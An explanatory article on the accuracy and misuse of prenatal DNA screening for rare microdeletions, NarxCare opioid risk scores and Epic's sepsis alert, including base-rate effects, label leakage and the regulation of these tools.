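A laboratory sequences many DNA fragments and matches each one to a chromosome. A fetus with Down syndrome has three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two. If the fetal fraction is 10%, the extra copy raises the number of chromosome 21 fragments by 5%, and software checks for that excess. *The First Case Report in Italy of Di George Syndrome* contrasts this counting method with one that uses SNPs, positions where people commonly differ by one letter of DNA. In the SNP method, software infers the number of chromosome copies from the mix of maternal and fetal variants.

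Some laboratories also screen for microdeletions, small missing pieces of a chromosome. The most common causes 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, or DiGeorge syndrome, which can cause heart defects, developmental delay and immune problems. The missing piece is usually about 3 million DNA letters long, from one copy of chromosome 22. In the counting method, this also shifts the count by 5%, but only within a region about a fifteenth as long as chromosome 21. With a fifteenth as many fragments, random variation is about four times larger relative to the count, so the shift is harder to tell from chance.

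The software then turns its calculation into a category. The test sold by Natera, a large American laboratory company, labels a pregnancy "high risk" if the estimated risk is 1 in 100 or more and "low risk" if it is lower, so a pregnancy labelled "high risk" can have up to a 99% chance of being unaffected.

### Why the test does worse on rare conditions

The best figures for Natera's test come from a study at 21 centres in six countries. It compared screening results with genetic tests on the fetus or newborn in about 18,000 pregnancies. Natera funded it, but an independent laboratory did the newborn testing without knowing the screening results. *Cell-free DNA screening for trisomies 21, 18, and 13* (Dar, Jacobsson and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for the three conditions caused by an extra chromosome, and *Cell-free DNA screening for prenatal detection of 22q11.2 deletion syndrome*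 (2022), by the same team, reports those for the microdeletion.

| Condition | Pregnancies affected | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positives that were right | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down syndrome (trisomy 21) | 1 in 179 | 99.0% | 99.97% | 97 of 102 | 95% |
| Edwards syndrome (trisomy 18) | 1 in 992 | 94.1% | 99.97% | 16 of 22 | 73% |
| Patau syndrome (trisomy 13) | 1 in 1,195 | 100% | 99.98% | 10 of 14 | 71% |
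| 22q11.2 deletion | 1 in 1,524 | 75.0% | 99.84% | 9 of 38 | 24% |

If 100 of 152,400 pregnancies have the deletion, the test finds 75 of them and wrongly flags 0.16% of the other 152,300, or about 244. Of the 319 positive results, 75 are correct, which gives the 24%.

The odds that a positive result is correct are about 19 to 1 for Down syndrome but about 1 to 3 for 22q11.2 deletion, a roughly sixtyfold difference. The largest cause is the deletion's lower base rate, which accounts for a factor of about 8. The deletion test's higher false-positive rate accounts for a factor of about 6, and its lower sensitivity for about 1.3. If the deletion test had the same false-positive rate as the Down syndrome test, about 64% of its positive results would be correct.

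The 24% is also uncertain (95% confidence interval 11% to 40%), because the study included only 12 affected pregnancies. In four of the nine pregnancies that the test correctly flagged, an ultrasound scan had already found a heart defect. Without those four, only 5 of 34 positive results (15%) were correct. The review *Validity and Utility of Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing for Copy Number Variations* cites an even lower figure, 4.9%, for women whose earlier scans were normal, though from a small sample. In *Positive cfDNA screening results for 22q11.2 deletion syndrome*, Soster, Dyr and colleagues (2023) examined 307 positive results from the laboratory company Labcorp and found that about half of the pregnancies had ultrasound findings at some point. A predictive value measured in a group like that may be much too high for a woman with a normal scan.

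A positive result is still strong evidence. It raises the chance of the deletion from 1 in 1,524 to about 1 in 4, which is ample reason to offer a diagnostic test. A negative result changes that chance much less. In the study, 99.98% of negative results were correct, but 99.93% of all the pregnancies were unaffected, so labeling every pregnancy "low risk" would have been correct almost as often.

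Some false alarms have a biological cause. The placenta can contain abnormal cells that the fetus does not have, a condition called placental mosaicism. Rink and Staat's *A Brief Guide to SMFM's Updated Prenatal Genetic Screening Recommendations* also mentions a twin that died early in pregnancy, fibroids and illness in the mother. Harmless variations in the mother's DNA can trigger a positive too, according to Fred Hutch's *False positives in prenatal tests* (2015). As with the PHQ-9, repeating the test would often reproduce the same errors. Chorionic villus sampling (CVS), one of the two diagnostic procedures, can also share an error with the screen because it collects cells from the placenta, whereas amniocentesis collects fetal cells from the fluid around the fetus. For that reason, Dar and colleagues did not accept mosaicism found only by CVS as confirmation.

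### The 2022 investigation and the official warning

In the January 2022 New York Times investigation *When They Warn of Rare Disorders, These Prenatal Tests Are Usually Wrong*, Kliff and Bhatia used data from several studies to calculate that, for the five leading microdeletion tests combined, about 85% of positive results were wrong. Aleteia's *New York Times study finds some prenatal testing incorrect* (2022) gives a range from 80% to 94%, with the highest rate for the Prader-Willi and Angelman syndromes test.

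Other tests in the investigation covered Wolf-Hirschhorn syndrome, found in 1 in 20,000 births, and cri-du-chat syndrome, found in 1 in 15,000, according to *Go read this NYT investigation on the inaccuracy of prenatal blood tests* (2022). Such poor results are unsurprising for conditions this rare. A cri-du-chat test as accurate as the 22q11.2 test in the table would have a positive predictive value of 3%. For at least half of its positives to be right, a cri-du-chat test with the same sensitivity could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 20,000 unaffected pregnancies.

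Some summaries overstated the findings. Aleteia wrote that the tests were incorrect 80% to 94% of the time, but those figures apply only to positive results. Natera's 22q11.2 test was correct in 99.8% of the pregnancies for which it returned a result. KQED's radio programme page, *False Positives the Norm for Some Prenatal Screening Tests*, applied the 85% figure to blood tests for "a range of fetal abnormalities". That description also covers Down syndrome, for which most positive results are correct.

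The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded in April with a public warning, *Genetic Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening Tests May Have False Results* (2022). The agency used 13 studies with more than 10,000 participants to estimate the tests' positive predictive value, which was about 90% for Down syndrome and between 2% and 30% for microdeletions. It told doctors not to diagnose from these tests alone, because a positive result means the fetus has a higher than average risk of the condition but does not confirm it. The FDA had not authorised any of the tests on sale.

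### What patients read and what laboratories say elsewhere

The FDA objected to words many laboratories used in their marketing, including "reliable", "highly accurate" and "peace of mind". It was concerned that these claims might lack sound evidence and could lead people to make decisions about a pregnancy based on the screen alone.

Patients and doctors can also misread an accurate figure. WGBH's *Oversold and misunderstood* (2014) describes how Stacie Chapman, nearly three months pregnant, screened positive for Edwards syndrome. Her doctor told her the test had a 99% detection rate and offered further testing, but Chapman wanted to end the pregnancy immediately. The detection rate is the share of affected pregnancies the test flags (its sensitivity), not the share of positive results that are correct (its positive predictive value). Neither Chapman nor her doctor understood that there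 was a good chance the result was wrong. In the later Natera study, six women previously at low risk screened positive for Edwards syndrome, and only three of those results were correct.

The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, described another case, in which a 25-year-old's screen reported Patau syndrome with "99% certainty". A diagnostic test later showed that the fetus did not have it. Her doctor had reassured her that the test is almost always wrong at her age. That may have overstated the risk of error, since 4 of 6 Patau positives among low-risk women under 35 in the Natera study were correct.

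Laboratories are more careful in other settings. Natera employees helped write the 22q11.2 paper, which says that doctors should follow a positive screen with a diagnostic test. Mullen, Gibbs and Javitt (2022), writing as lawyers for the industry, likewise say in *FDA Issues Safety Warning Regarding Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing* that laboratories do not intend the tests to diagnose anything. When BillionToOne (2026), another laboratory company, launched a follow-up blood test, its chief medical officer said that a high-risk result "does not give you a diagnosis". The company had a commercial reason to stress this, since it was selling the follow-up test.

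Natera's *22q11.2 deletion syndrome*, a page for patients that promotes the benefits of early detection, cites the study as showing that the syndrome is more common than previously reported. Dar and colleagues were more cautious, noting that the four pregnancies with known heart defects may have inflated the figure, which would be 1 in 2,312 without them.

### Pregnancies ended without a confirming test

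In its warning, the FDA states that women have ended pregnancies based only on screening results, but it doesn't give a number or identify the reports behind the statement. ProPublica's *They trusted their prenatal test* says that the New England Center for Investigative Reporting described the same problem in 2014, including abortions after results that turned out to be false. These reports give good reason to believe that this has happened, but they don't show how often.

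Abortions that follow a wrong screening result would be difficult to count, because if nobody tests the fetus before or after the abortion, nobody learns whether the screen was right. Counting the women who declined a diagnostic test doesn't solve this, since many of them continue the pregnancy. In the 22q11.2 study, 17 of the 38 women with high-risk results had no diagnostic test during pregnancy. Three of the 12 affected pregnancies ended in abortion, all after a diagnostic test. But the study enrolled only women who planned to give birth at a participating hospital and could provide a sample from the newborn, so we can't use it to estimate how often such abortions happen in ordinary practice.

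Most positive screening results for Down syndrome are correct, so some abortions without a confirming test follow a correct result. For rare microdeletions, though, most positives are wrong. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine (SMFM), which represents American specialists in high-risk pregnancy, recommends invasive testing to confirm any positive result before an abortion, even for the more accurate tests. Its advice was published by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP).

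### The case for screening

Supporters of the test argue that it spares many women an invasive procedure. Doctors used to offer amniocentesis or CVS to many women because of their age or the result of an older, less accurate blood test, and these procedures have become much less common since DNA screening arrived. In the Natera study, 4,728 women who were already at high risk of a trisomy received a screening result. The DNA test flagged 103 of them, and 97 of those results were right. It missed one affected pregnancy. If only the flagged women had an invasive test, more than 4,600 others would avoid it.

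Dar and colleagues also defend screening for 22q11.2 deletion. They argue that its positive predictive value is low but still higher than that of the traditional first-trimester screen, which doctors have long accepted. First-trimester scans showed no problem in any of the 11 affected pregnancies scanned then. An early diagnosis lets parents choose a hospital that can treat heart defects, and lets doctors treat low calcium soon after birth.

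Bevilacqua, Jani and colleagues (2021) state in *Performance of a targeted cell-free DNA prenatal test for 22q11.2 deletion* that the deletion is more common than Edwards and Patau syndromes combined. This was not true in the Natera study as a whole, where many mothers were older and therefore more likely to have a fetus with a trisomy. Among the study's low-risk women, the two trisomies together were about as common as the deletion was in the whole study.

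The tests are also improving. Natera later developed a version that uses a neural network and sequences high-risk samples more deeply. Dar and colleagues tried it on the same pregnancies without revealing the outcomes to the laboratory, and 10 of its 19 positives were right (53%, with a confidence interval from 29% to 76%). In *High positive predictive value 22q11.2 microdeletion screening by prenatal cell-free DNA testing*, Hammer, Pierson and colleagues assessed another approach, which increases the fetal fraction before analysis.

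These arguments are weaker for the rarest conditions. Mary Norton, the senior author of both Natera papers, told the New York Times that testing for them was "a little like running mammograms on kids", and that she thought it was purely marketing.

### Guidance and regulation in 2026

Current American guidance, set out in *Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine Consult Series #74* (Rink, Dugoff and Kuller, 2025), recommends making screening for the common trisomies available to every pregnant patient but advises against routine screening for any microdeletion. It recommends counselling patients who want 22q11.2 screening before they have it, and offering a diagnostic test instead to those who want to know about missing or duplicated pieces of DNA. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists endorses this guidance.

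Geneticists disagree about whether to screen for the 22q11.2 deletion. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics supports screening, according to *An overview of current prenatal genetic screening and diagnosis guidelines* (Santoli, 2025). Predictive value alone doesn't settle the disagreement. The newer Natera test's predictive value for the deletion is 53%, close to the 50% for Edwards syndrome in low-risk women, and every society accepts screening for Edwards. But the deletion's effects are harder to predict, so even with a confirmed result, parents know less about what to expect.

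Federal regulation has moved backwards. Most of these screens are laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself, and FDA had generally not enforced its medical device rules on such tests since 1976. ProPublica reports that FDA nearly began to do so about six years before the warning but backed down. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have phased in requirements over four years, including review before sale. FDA planned to make exceptions for many existing tests, so prenatal screens already on the market might have been exempt from some of the requirements.

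A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on March 31, 2025. The law lets FDA regulate devices. According to Papagiannopoulos in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, the judge took "devices" to mean physical products and considered a laboratory test a professional service. He compared it to a radiologist's reading of an X-ray, which is not a device even though the X-ray machine is. The government did not appeal, and FDA withdrew the rule in September 2025.

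*FDA withdraws final rule regulating lab-developed tests*, an article in the laboratory trade magazine CLP, describes this as a return to "enforcement discretion", meaning that FDA chooses not to apply its rules. Papagiannopoulos reads the judgment as going further, because it holds that FDA has no power to apply its rules to these tests unless Congress grants it.

A separate federal law still sets standards for laboratories' staff and quality control and requires inspections. It does not cover clinical validity, or how accurately a test identifies the condition it is meant to find, and for most laboratory-developed tests no other federal rule does either. FDA review could have required evidence of accuracy and controlled what laboratories claimed, though microdeletions would have remained just as rare. Congress has repeatedly considered bills to settle who should regulate these tests but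 has passed none.

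## Opioid risk scores used to refuse prescriptions

NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health), is software that scores American patients on their prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. Doctors and pharmacists see the scores when they decide whether to supply a painkiller, and some patients say they went without one because of a high score. A clinician can interview a patient with a high overdose score to find out whether they are addicted now, but no test can confirm that they will overdose next year. Doctors can check a positive prenatal screen, by contrast, with amniocentesis.

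### How NarxCare turns prescriptions into scores

Almost every US state keeps a prescription drug monitoring program, a database of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense to each person. Most states require doctors and pharmacists to check it, according to WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021). KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* reports that more than 40 states and territories run their databases on Bamboo Health's technology. Bamboo's separate NarxCare product analyses the records, and the company says five of the six largest pharmacy retailers use it.

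Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023), a guide on the Idaho licensing agency's website, explains the calculation. Each patient gets three "Narx Scores", for narcotics (opioids), sedatives and stimulants. For the narcotics score, the software looks at how many prescribers and pharmacies the patient has used, the total dose, and the number of days on which prescriptions overlap. It does this over four periods, from the past two months to the past two years, and converts each figure to a rank from 0 to 99 against other patients in the state's database. It then averages the ranks over the four periods and combines them with fixed weights. The overview gives this example:

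| Measure | Average rank | Weight | Rank × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 77 | 1 | 77 |
| Pharmacies | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Opioid dose | 84 | 3 | 252 |
| Sedative dose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlapping days | 57 | 2 | 114 |

The last column adds up to 504 and the weights to 8, so the weighted average is 63. The software then attaches the number of active opioid prescriptions as a final digit. This patient has two, so the score is 632.

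The score measures how much of a drug a patient has received, how recently and from how many sources. It doesn't estimate the probability of any outcome, but a doctor could easily read 632 as a 63% risk. A doctor could also take 632 to be slightly above the median, when only about 1% of patients score 600 or more. Bamboo Health says that patients who take large amounts in line with guidelines will score between about 200 and 500, and that quite different histories can produce the same number. Serious illness can also raise a score, because it often means seeing several specialists. WIRED cites a study in which 20% of the patients most likely to look like "doctor shoppers" had cancer.

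A separate Overdose Risk Score, also from 000 to 999, is based on an outcome, death from unintentional overdose. Bamboo Health built it using logistic regression, which weights each input and adds up the results to estimate the odds of an event. The company compared more than 5,000 people in one Midwestern state who died of an unintentional overdose with about 500,000 patients who did not. The original version's nine inputs all came from the prescription database, and the total opioid dose over the past year counted most.

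Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) describes a later version with ten inputs. The largest, with 30% of the weight, is past treatment with medication for opioid addiction. Being male accounts for another 16%. In the manual's example, a 56-year-old man with one testosterone prescription in the past year scores 320, and the only contributing factors listed are his age and sex.

Many hospitals display the Narx Scores at the top of the patient's record or next to the vital signs, and Bamboo Health encourages clinicians to look at them early in a visit. The overview also warns repeatedly that none of the information "should be used as sole justification for providing or refusing to provide medications". This wording still allows a score to be one reason among several, but doesn't specify how much weight it deserves.

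### What the scores predict

Misuse, addiction and overdose are different outcomes. The pain specialist Lynn Webster, quoted by Anson in *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*, points out that some patients overdose on drugs they take exactly as prescribed, and that some people with an addiction never overdose. The interpretation of each study of these scores therefore depends on which outcome it measured.

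For the original version of Bamboo Health's Overdose Risk Score, the overview reports a sensitivity of 57%, a specificity of 81% and a positive predictive value of 75% for death from an unintentional overdose. These figures are consistent only if about half of the people in the test had died. In the data the company used to build the score, about 1 in 100 had died. At that rate, the same sensitivity and specificity give a positive predictive value of 3%. Even in the top band, from 800 to 999, only 32 of 224 people (14%) had died. The share among real patients is probably lower still, because the company chose to include about 100 living patients for each death.

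The score ranked people well in that data, where the top band had 29 times the odds of death of the bottom band. It did much worse in data from a second state, covering 2017 to 2023, where people scoring 600 or more had only 4.4 times the odds of the bottom band. Overall sensitivity was 63% and specificity 41%, so a positive result multiplied the odds of death by 0.63 ÷ 0.59, or about 1.07, which is almost no evidence. Bamboo Health says this is because illegal opioids, which don't appear in prescription records, had become a much larger cause of death. More patients were also taking medication for addiction, which the score counted towards their opioid dose.

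For the newer version, Bamboo Health reports a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 73% in a second state, which would be a large improvement. These figures are hard to reconcile with the manual's own table, where 75% of the people who died scored 300 or more, but so did about 64% of those who did not, giving a specificity of about 36%. The manual now states that the score "does not predict" whether a patient will die of an overdose, and describes it as a measure of how closely the patient resembles people who did.

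The main independent study, *Validation and threshold identification of a prescription drug monitoring program clinical opioid risk metric* (Cochran, Brown and colleagues, 2021), compared the narcotics score with ASSIST, a WHO screening interview about substance use, among people collecting opioids at 19 pharmacies. It assessed risky substance use, not overdose. Bamboo Health, which presents the study as validation of its product, reports 1,523 participants.

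The score and the interview agreed at a kappa of only 0.35. Both measures placed the same 37% of people at low risk and the same 32% or so at moderate or high risk. False positives, people with a raised score but low risk according to the interview, made up 17.2% of the total and about a third of those with a raised score. False negatives made up 13.4%. People with false positive results were more likely to be disabled or in severe pain, and people with false negative results were more likely to have overdosed before.

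Cochran and colleagues conclude that the score could be a useful first screen, with an accuracy of 86.5%. That figure appears to count false positives as successes, on the grounds that these patients need help with their pain. Counting them this way is reasonable if a high score leads a pharmacist to ask about pain, but not if it leads to a refusal, because these patients then lose the treatment they need.

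Other researchers have built imitations of the Overdose Risk Score because its full formula is secret. The economist Angela Kilby trained one on insurance claims to predict a diagnosis of opioid addiction. WIRED reports that 11% of the people in its top 1% of scores had the diagnosis. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) used Bamboo Health's published list of inputs to build models that predicted the use of addiction medication in California's prescription database and opioid-related harms in insurance claims. The models' positive predictive values, meaning the share of flagged people who had the predicted outcome, ranged from 1% to 32%.

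Wang and colleagues contrast this with the company's 75% and suggest that undisclosed inputs or processing might explain the gap, but most of the gap is due to the base rate. About 1% of patients in the California data and 11% in the insurance data had the outcome. At those rates, Bamboo Health's own sensitivity and specificity would give predictive values of 3% and 27%.

Kilby also found that the risk scores in her data were not correlated with how receiving opioids affected a patient. Better prediction wouldn't solve this problem, because the scores estimate how likely a patient is to become addicted, while a doctor needs to know whether a prescription will do that patient more harm than good.

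A tool can also predict well without helping anyone. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, noted that nobody had tested how the Overdose Risk Score affects patients' health. They contrast it with STORM, a tool that the Veterans Health Administration uses to choose patients for case review. Its developers tested it on 1.1 million patients, and researchers then ran randomised evaluations of its use. (Several of the paper's authors work for the Department of Veterans Affairs.)

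### False alarms in Epic's tool

Epic, the health-records company, has an opioid risk score that uses a patient's health record to estimate the risk of an addiction diagnosis or an overdose within a year. *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (Hooker, Rossom and colleagues, 2026) compared the score's predictions with outcomes for 704,764 primary care patients, none of whom had an addiction diagnosis at the start.

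The tool put 2,665 patients at high risk, and 185 of them had an addiction diagnosis or an overdose in the following year, a positive predictive value of 6.9%. It missed another 2,177 patients who did, or 92% of the total. (Anson reports a "false positive rate" of 92.2%, but that is the share of affected patients the tool missed.)

Hooker and colleagues conclude that the tool produces too many false alarms. A high score was still informative, since it raised the chance of addiction or overdose from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 14. In *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, Hooker told Filter that the tool's design already allowed for nine false alarms in every ten flags, and she was more concerned about the missed cases. The tool also can't predict overdoses among people already diagnosed with addiction, because it combines addiction and overdose in one outcome and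 therefore excludes them.

### From a high score to a refusal

WIRED describes the case of Kathryn, a 32-year-old graduate student in Michigan identified by her middle name. In July 2020 a hospital admitted her with severe endometriosis pain and gave her intravenous opioids. On the fourth day, a staff member told her that the opioids would stop, mentioned how high her scores were, and said she obviously needed help that was "not pain-related". The hospital discharged her while she was still in pain. About two weeks later, her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report.

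Kathryn came to suspect that her two dogs had raised her score. Vets had prescribed them opioids, sedatives and barbiturates, and such prescriptions are recorded under the owner's name. The company says that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise a person's scores. Kathryn also took a sedative, which adds to the risk of overdose with opioids. The score doesn't show which explanation is right. The staff member could probably have found out by checking the list of prescriptions and asking a few questions, but instead treated a measure of prescriptions as something close to a diagnosis of addiction. In a 2022 letter to California officials, the California Society of Addiction Medicine warned that people very often use screening tools "as if they were diagnostic instruments".

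In 2018 six pharmacies turned away Ryan Ward, a recovery advocate in Florida, when he tried to get buprenorphine, an opioid that treats addiction and at least halves the death rate. A pharmacist at a seventh found that he had a very high Overdose Risk Score, which the buprenorphine itself had probably raised. The pharmacist realised that it made no sense to refuse him a drug that prevents overdoses, and filled the prescription.

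Prescribers also have reasons to refuse even if they don't believe the score. Doctors can lose their licence for not checking the database, and in some states police can search it without a warrant. KFF Health News reports that police raided the office of Lesly Pompy, a Michigan pain specialist, in 2016 because of his prescribing patterns. Regulators suspended his licence and prosecutors charged him, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in January 2023. A doctor who wrongly refuses a painkiller is much less likely to face such consequences, so a refusal doesn't necessarily indicate automation bias. Pharmacists can also decline to fill a prescription, so a doctor who disregards the score can't guarantee that the patient will get the drug.

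*Vigilant Algorithms and the Contagion of Risk in Automated Opioid Risk Assessment* (2026), a study based on interviews and observation in clinics, found that doctors felt their careers were tied to their patients' scores. But it also found that some refused to go along with the scores, while others anticipated them or adapted them to their own way of working.

Webster had seen a similar misuse of his own questionnaire, the Opioid Risk Tool, which he published in 2005. He meant it to identify patients who needed closer monitoring. The tool gave women 3 points for a history of childhood sexual abuse and men none, and he later learned that doctors were refusing women opioids because of their answer to that question. A revised version omits the question.

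### What is known about the harm

The evidence that NarxCare scores lead to refusals comes mostly from accounts by patients, many of whom met in online groups for chronic pain. These accounts give good reason to think such refusals happen, but they can't show how often, or how many patients the scores have protected.

WIRED reports that, according to the company's own data, opioid prescribing fell about 10% faster in six states after they introduced NarxCare. The data don't show whether patients were better or worse off. Kilby studied prescription databases, not NarxCare's scores, using insurance claims from 38 states that introduced the databases between 2004 and 2014. She found that cutting back on opioids led to higher medical spending, more pain among hospital patients and more missed workdays.

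Other research found that stopping long-term opioids without effective alternative care was associated with nearly three times the risk of overdose death. Some of that difference may arise because doctors stop opioids for patients who are already in danger, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that a patient with a lower score is safer. Cleveland Clinic's *Optimize patients for surgery by reducing their overdose risk score* makes the score itself the target in its title. Ending a long-standing prescription would usually lower a dose-based score over time, even if the patient turned to illegal drugs as a result.

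### The petition to the FDA

In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit, petitioned the FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device and take it off the market. According to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device*, the Center argued that the software had changed how doctors practise and kept patients from getting treatment they might need. Bamboo Health replied that NarxCare is "expressly exempt from FDA regulation" because it makes no clinical recommendations and only helps clinicians reach their own decisions.

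The company's documents have not always supported that defence. McElfresh and colleagues found marketing material that described the Overdose Risk Score as only for raising awareness, while user guides recommended specific actions for different score ranges. Wang and colleagues argue that, under the FDA's own guidance, software that gives a risk score for a condition counts as a device.

Anson reports that the FDA rejected the petition on procedural grounds, so the rejection doesn't settle NarxCare's legal status or its accuracy. Webster, now a senior fellow at the center that filed the petition, says a risk label in a patient's chart can take on "a false authority".

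## Sepsis alerts that partly repeat doctors' own suspicion

Doctors' own orders can set off a widely used hospital alert for sepsis, just as their past prescriptions determine a patient's NarxCare score. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Epic makes the alert, as well as the opioid tool with many false alarms. The first version of its sepsis model relied partly on the tests and drugs that doctors order when they already suspect sepsis, so a doctor could take an alert as independent evidence when it partly reflected her own suspicion.

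### How the alert works

Sepsis is hard to recognise early because its symptoms are vague, and delay is dangerous. Epic's sepsis model checks each patient's electronic record every 15 or 20 minutes and produces a sepsis score from 0 to 100. Epic developed the first version, a logistic regression model, from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems. Its inputs included demographic details, laboratory results and medication, including antibiotics.

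Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes the alert at two Houston hospitals that used a threshold of 6. When a doctor or nurse opened the chart of a patient who had reached that score, a pop-up message interrupted them.

Epic said its sepsis model indicates "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A doctor could read that wording to mean that the score is a percentage chance of sepsis, but the first large independent test found the model poorly calibrated.

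### The Michigan test and the dispute over definitions

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) ran that test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. They measured the *area under the curve*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model got 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

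With a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, so staff would have to assess about eight of them to find one case. If staff instead reassessed patients at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

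Much of the dispute with Epic was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect trained its model to detect the cases doctors had already spotted, at the moment they spotted them. His team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh adds that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, since the two sides had defined sepsis differently. But a model can do well by Epic's definition without finding any patients whom doctors would have missed.

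According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning a hospital would do before using the model. The threshold can't explain the area under the curve of 0.63, because that measure doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67%.

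Epic's stronger argument was that the model is meant to find patients whose sepsis is hard to recognise, and that it had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics promptly. That is one for every 38 patients flagged, which might be worth the effort for a disease this deadly. But Healthcare Innovation also reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed got timely antibiotics. Together, these figures imply that the model flagged about 39% of the sepsis patients whom doctors treated promptly and only about 21% of those they treated late, so it did worse on the patients Epic wanted it to find. This may be partly because obvious cases are easier for both doctors and software to recognise, but the model may also have been detecting what the doctors had already done.

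### Alerts that arrive too late

Ostermayer and colleagues looked at timing in 145,885 visits that began in the two Houston emergency departments in 2023. The alert fired in 7,183 of them, and 550 of those patients developed sepsis within the next six hours, a positive predictive value of 7.6%. Over the whole hospital visit, 2,253 of the flagged patients had sepsis, which raises the figure to 31.4%.

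The 31.4% figure overstates how often the alert gave advance warning. In half of the 2,253 cases the alert came after sepsis had begun, so only about 16% of all alerts were followed by sepsis. The median lead time was zero minutes, and in the middle 80% of cases the alert came between 12 hours before onset and almost seven hours after it. The alert was live throughout the study, so it may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics used to identify sepsis.

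Other studies compared the alert with what doctors did. In one emergency department study, reported by The Hospitalist, doctors had often ordered antibiotics before the alert fired. In another, described by EHRIntelligence, clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher, more accurate thresholds. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*) that most of its customers used lower thresholds, which give earlier alerts but also more false ones.

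### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the score

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether the model depended on doctors' suspicion. They used 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and recorded when doctors first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (to check for bacteria) or a test for lactate (which rises when the body is under severe strain). In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy using only scores from before certain points in the stay.

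| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

When Kamran and colleagues used only scores from before a blood culture order, the area under the curve was 0.53. Doctors tend to order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so this suggests that the model performed well mainly once a doctor was already suspicious. Of the patients flagged before any of the orders, 5% went on to have sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so an alert at that stage gave essentially no information. Kamran and colleagues call this problem *label leakage*, when a model's inputs already contain signs of the answer it is supposed to predict.

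Leakage explains only part of the drop. Early in a stay, there is less information of any kind, and patients may not yet be very ill. To separate these effects, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its area under the curve fell from 0.60 before the sepsis criteria were met to 0.51 before any order, while Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. It seems that much of the drop happened because early prediction is hard, and some because Epic's model relied on doctors' actions.

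The 0.53 is the chance that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) misleadingly describes it as the proportion of patients with sepsis who were given higher risk scores.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A doctor who treats the alert as independent confirmation can become too confident. Suppose 5% of patients on a ward have sepsis, or odds of 1 to 19.

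1. The doctor examines a patient called Ben and finds a fever, a fast pulse and confusion. Suppose this combination is eight times as common in patients with sepsis as in others. The odds become 8 to 19, or a 30% chance.
2. She orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders go into Ben's record, his next score passes 6, and the alert fires.
3. She knows that an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by 1.94, a figure that Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, calculate from the 2021 Michigan results. She applies it to her 30% and concludes that Ben has a 45% chance of sepsis.

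The last step is wrong. The 1.94 comes from comparing how often the alert fires in all patients with sepsis and in all those without it, including many whom no doctor suspected of having it. She needs the same comparison for only those patients whose doctors had already placed the orders she placed. If her orders caused the alert, it would have fired whether or not Ben had sepsis, so the multiplier is 1 and his chance is still 30%. She has counted the fever, pulse and confusion once from her own examination and again through the orders they led her to place.

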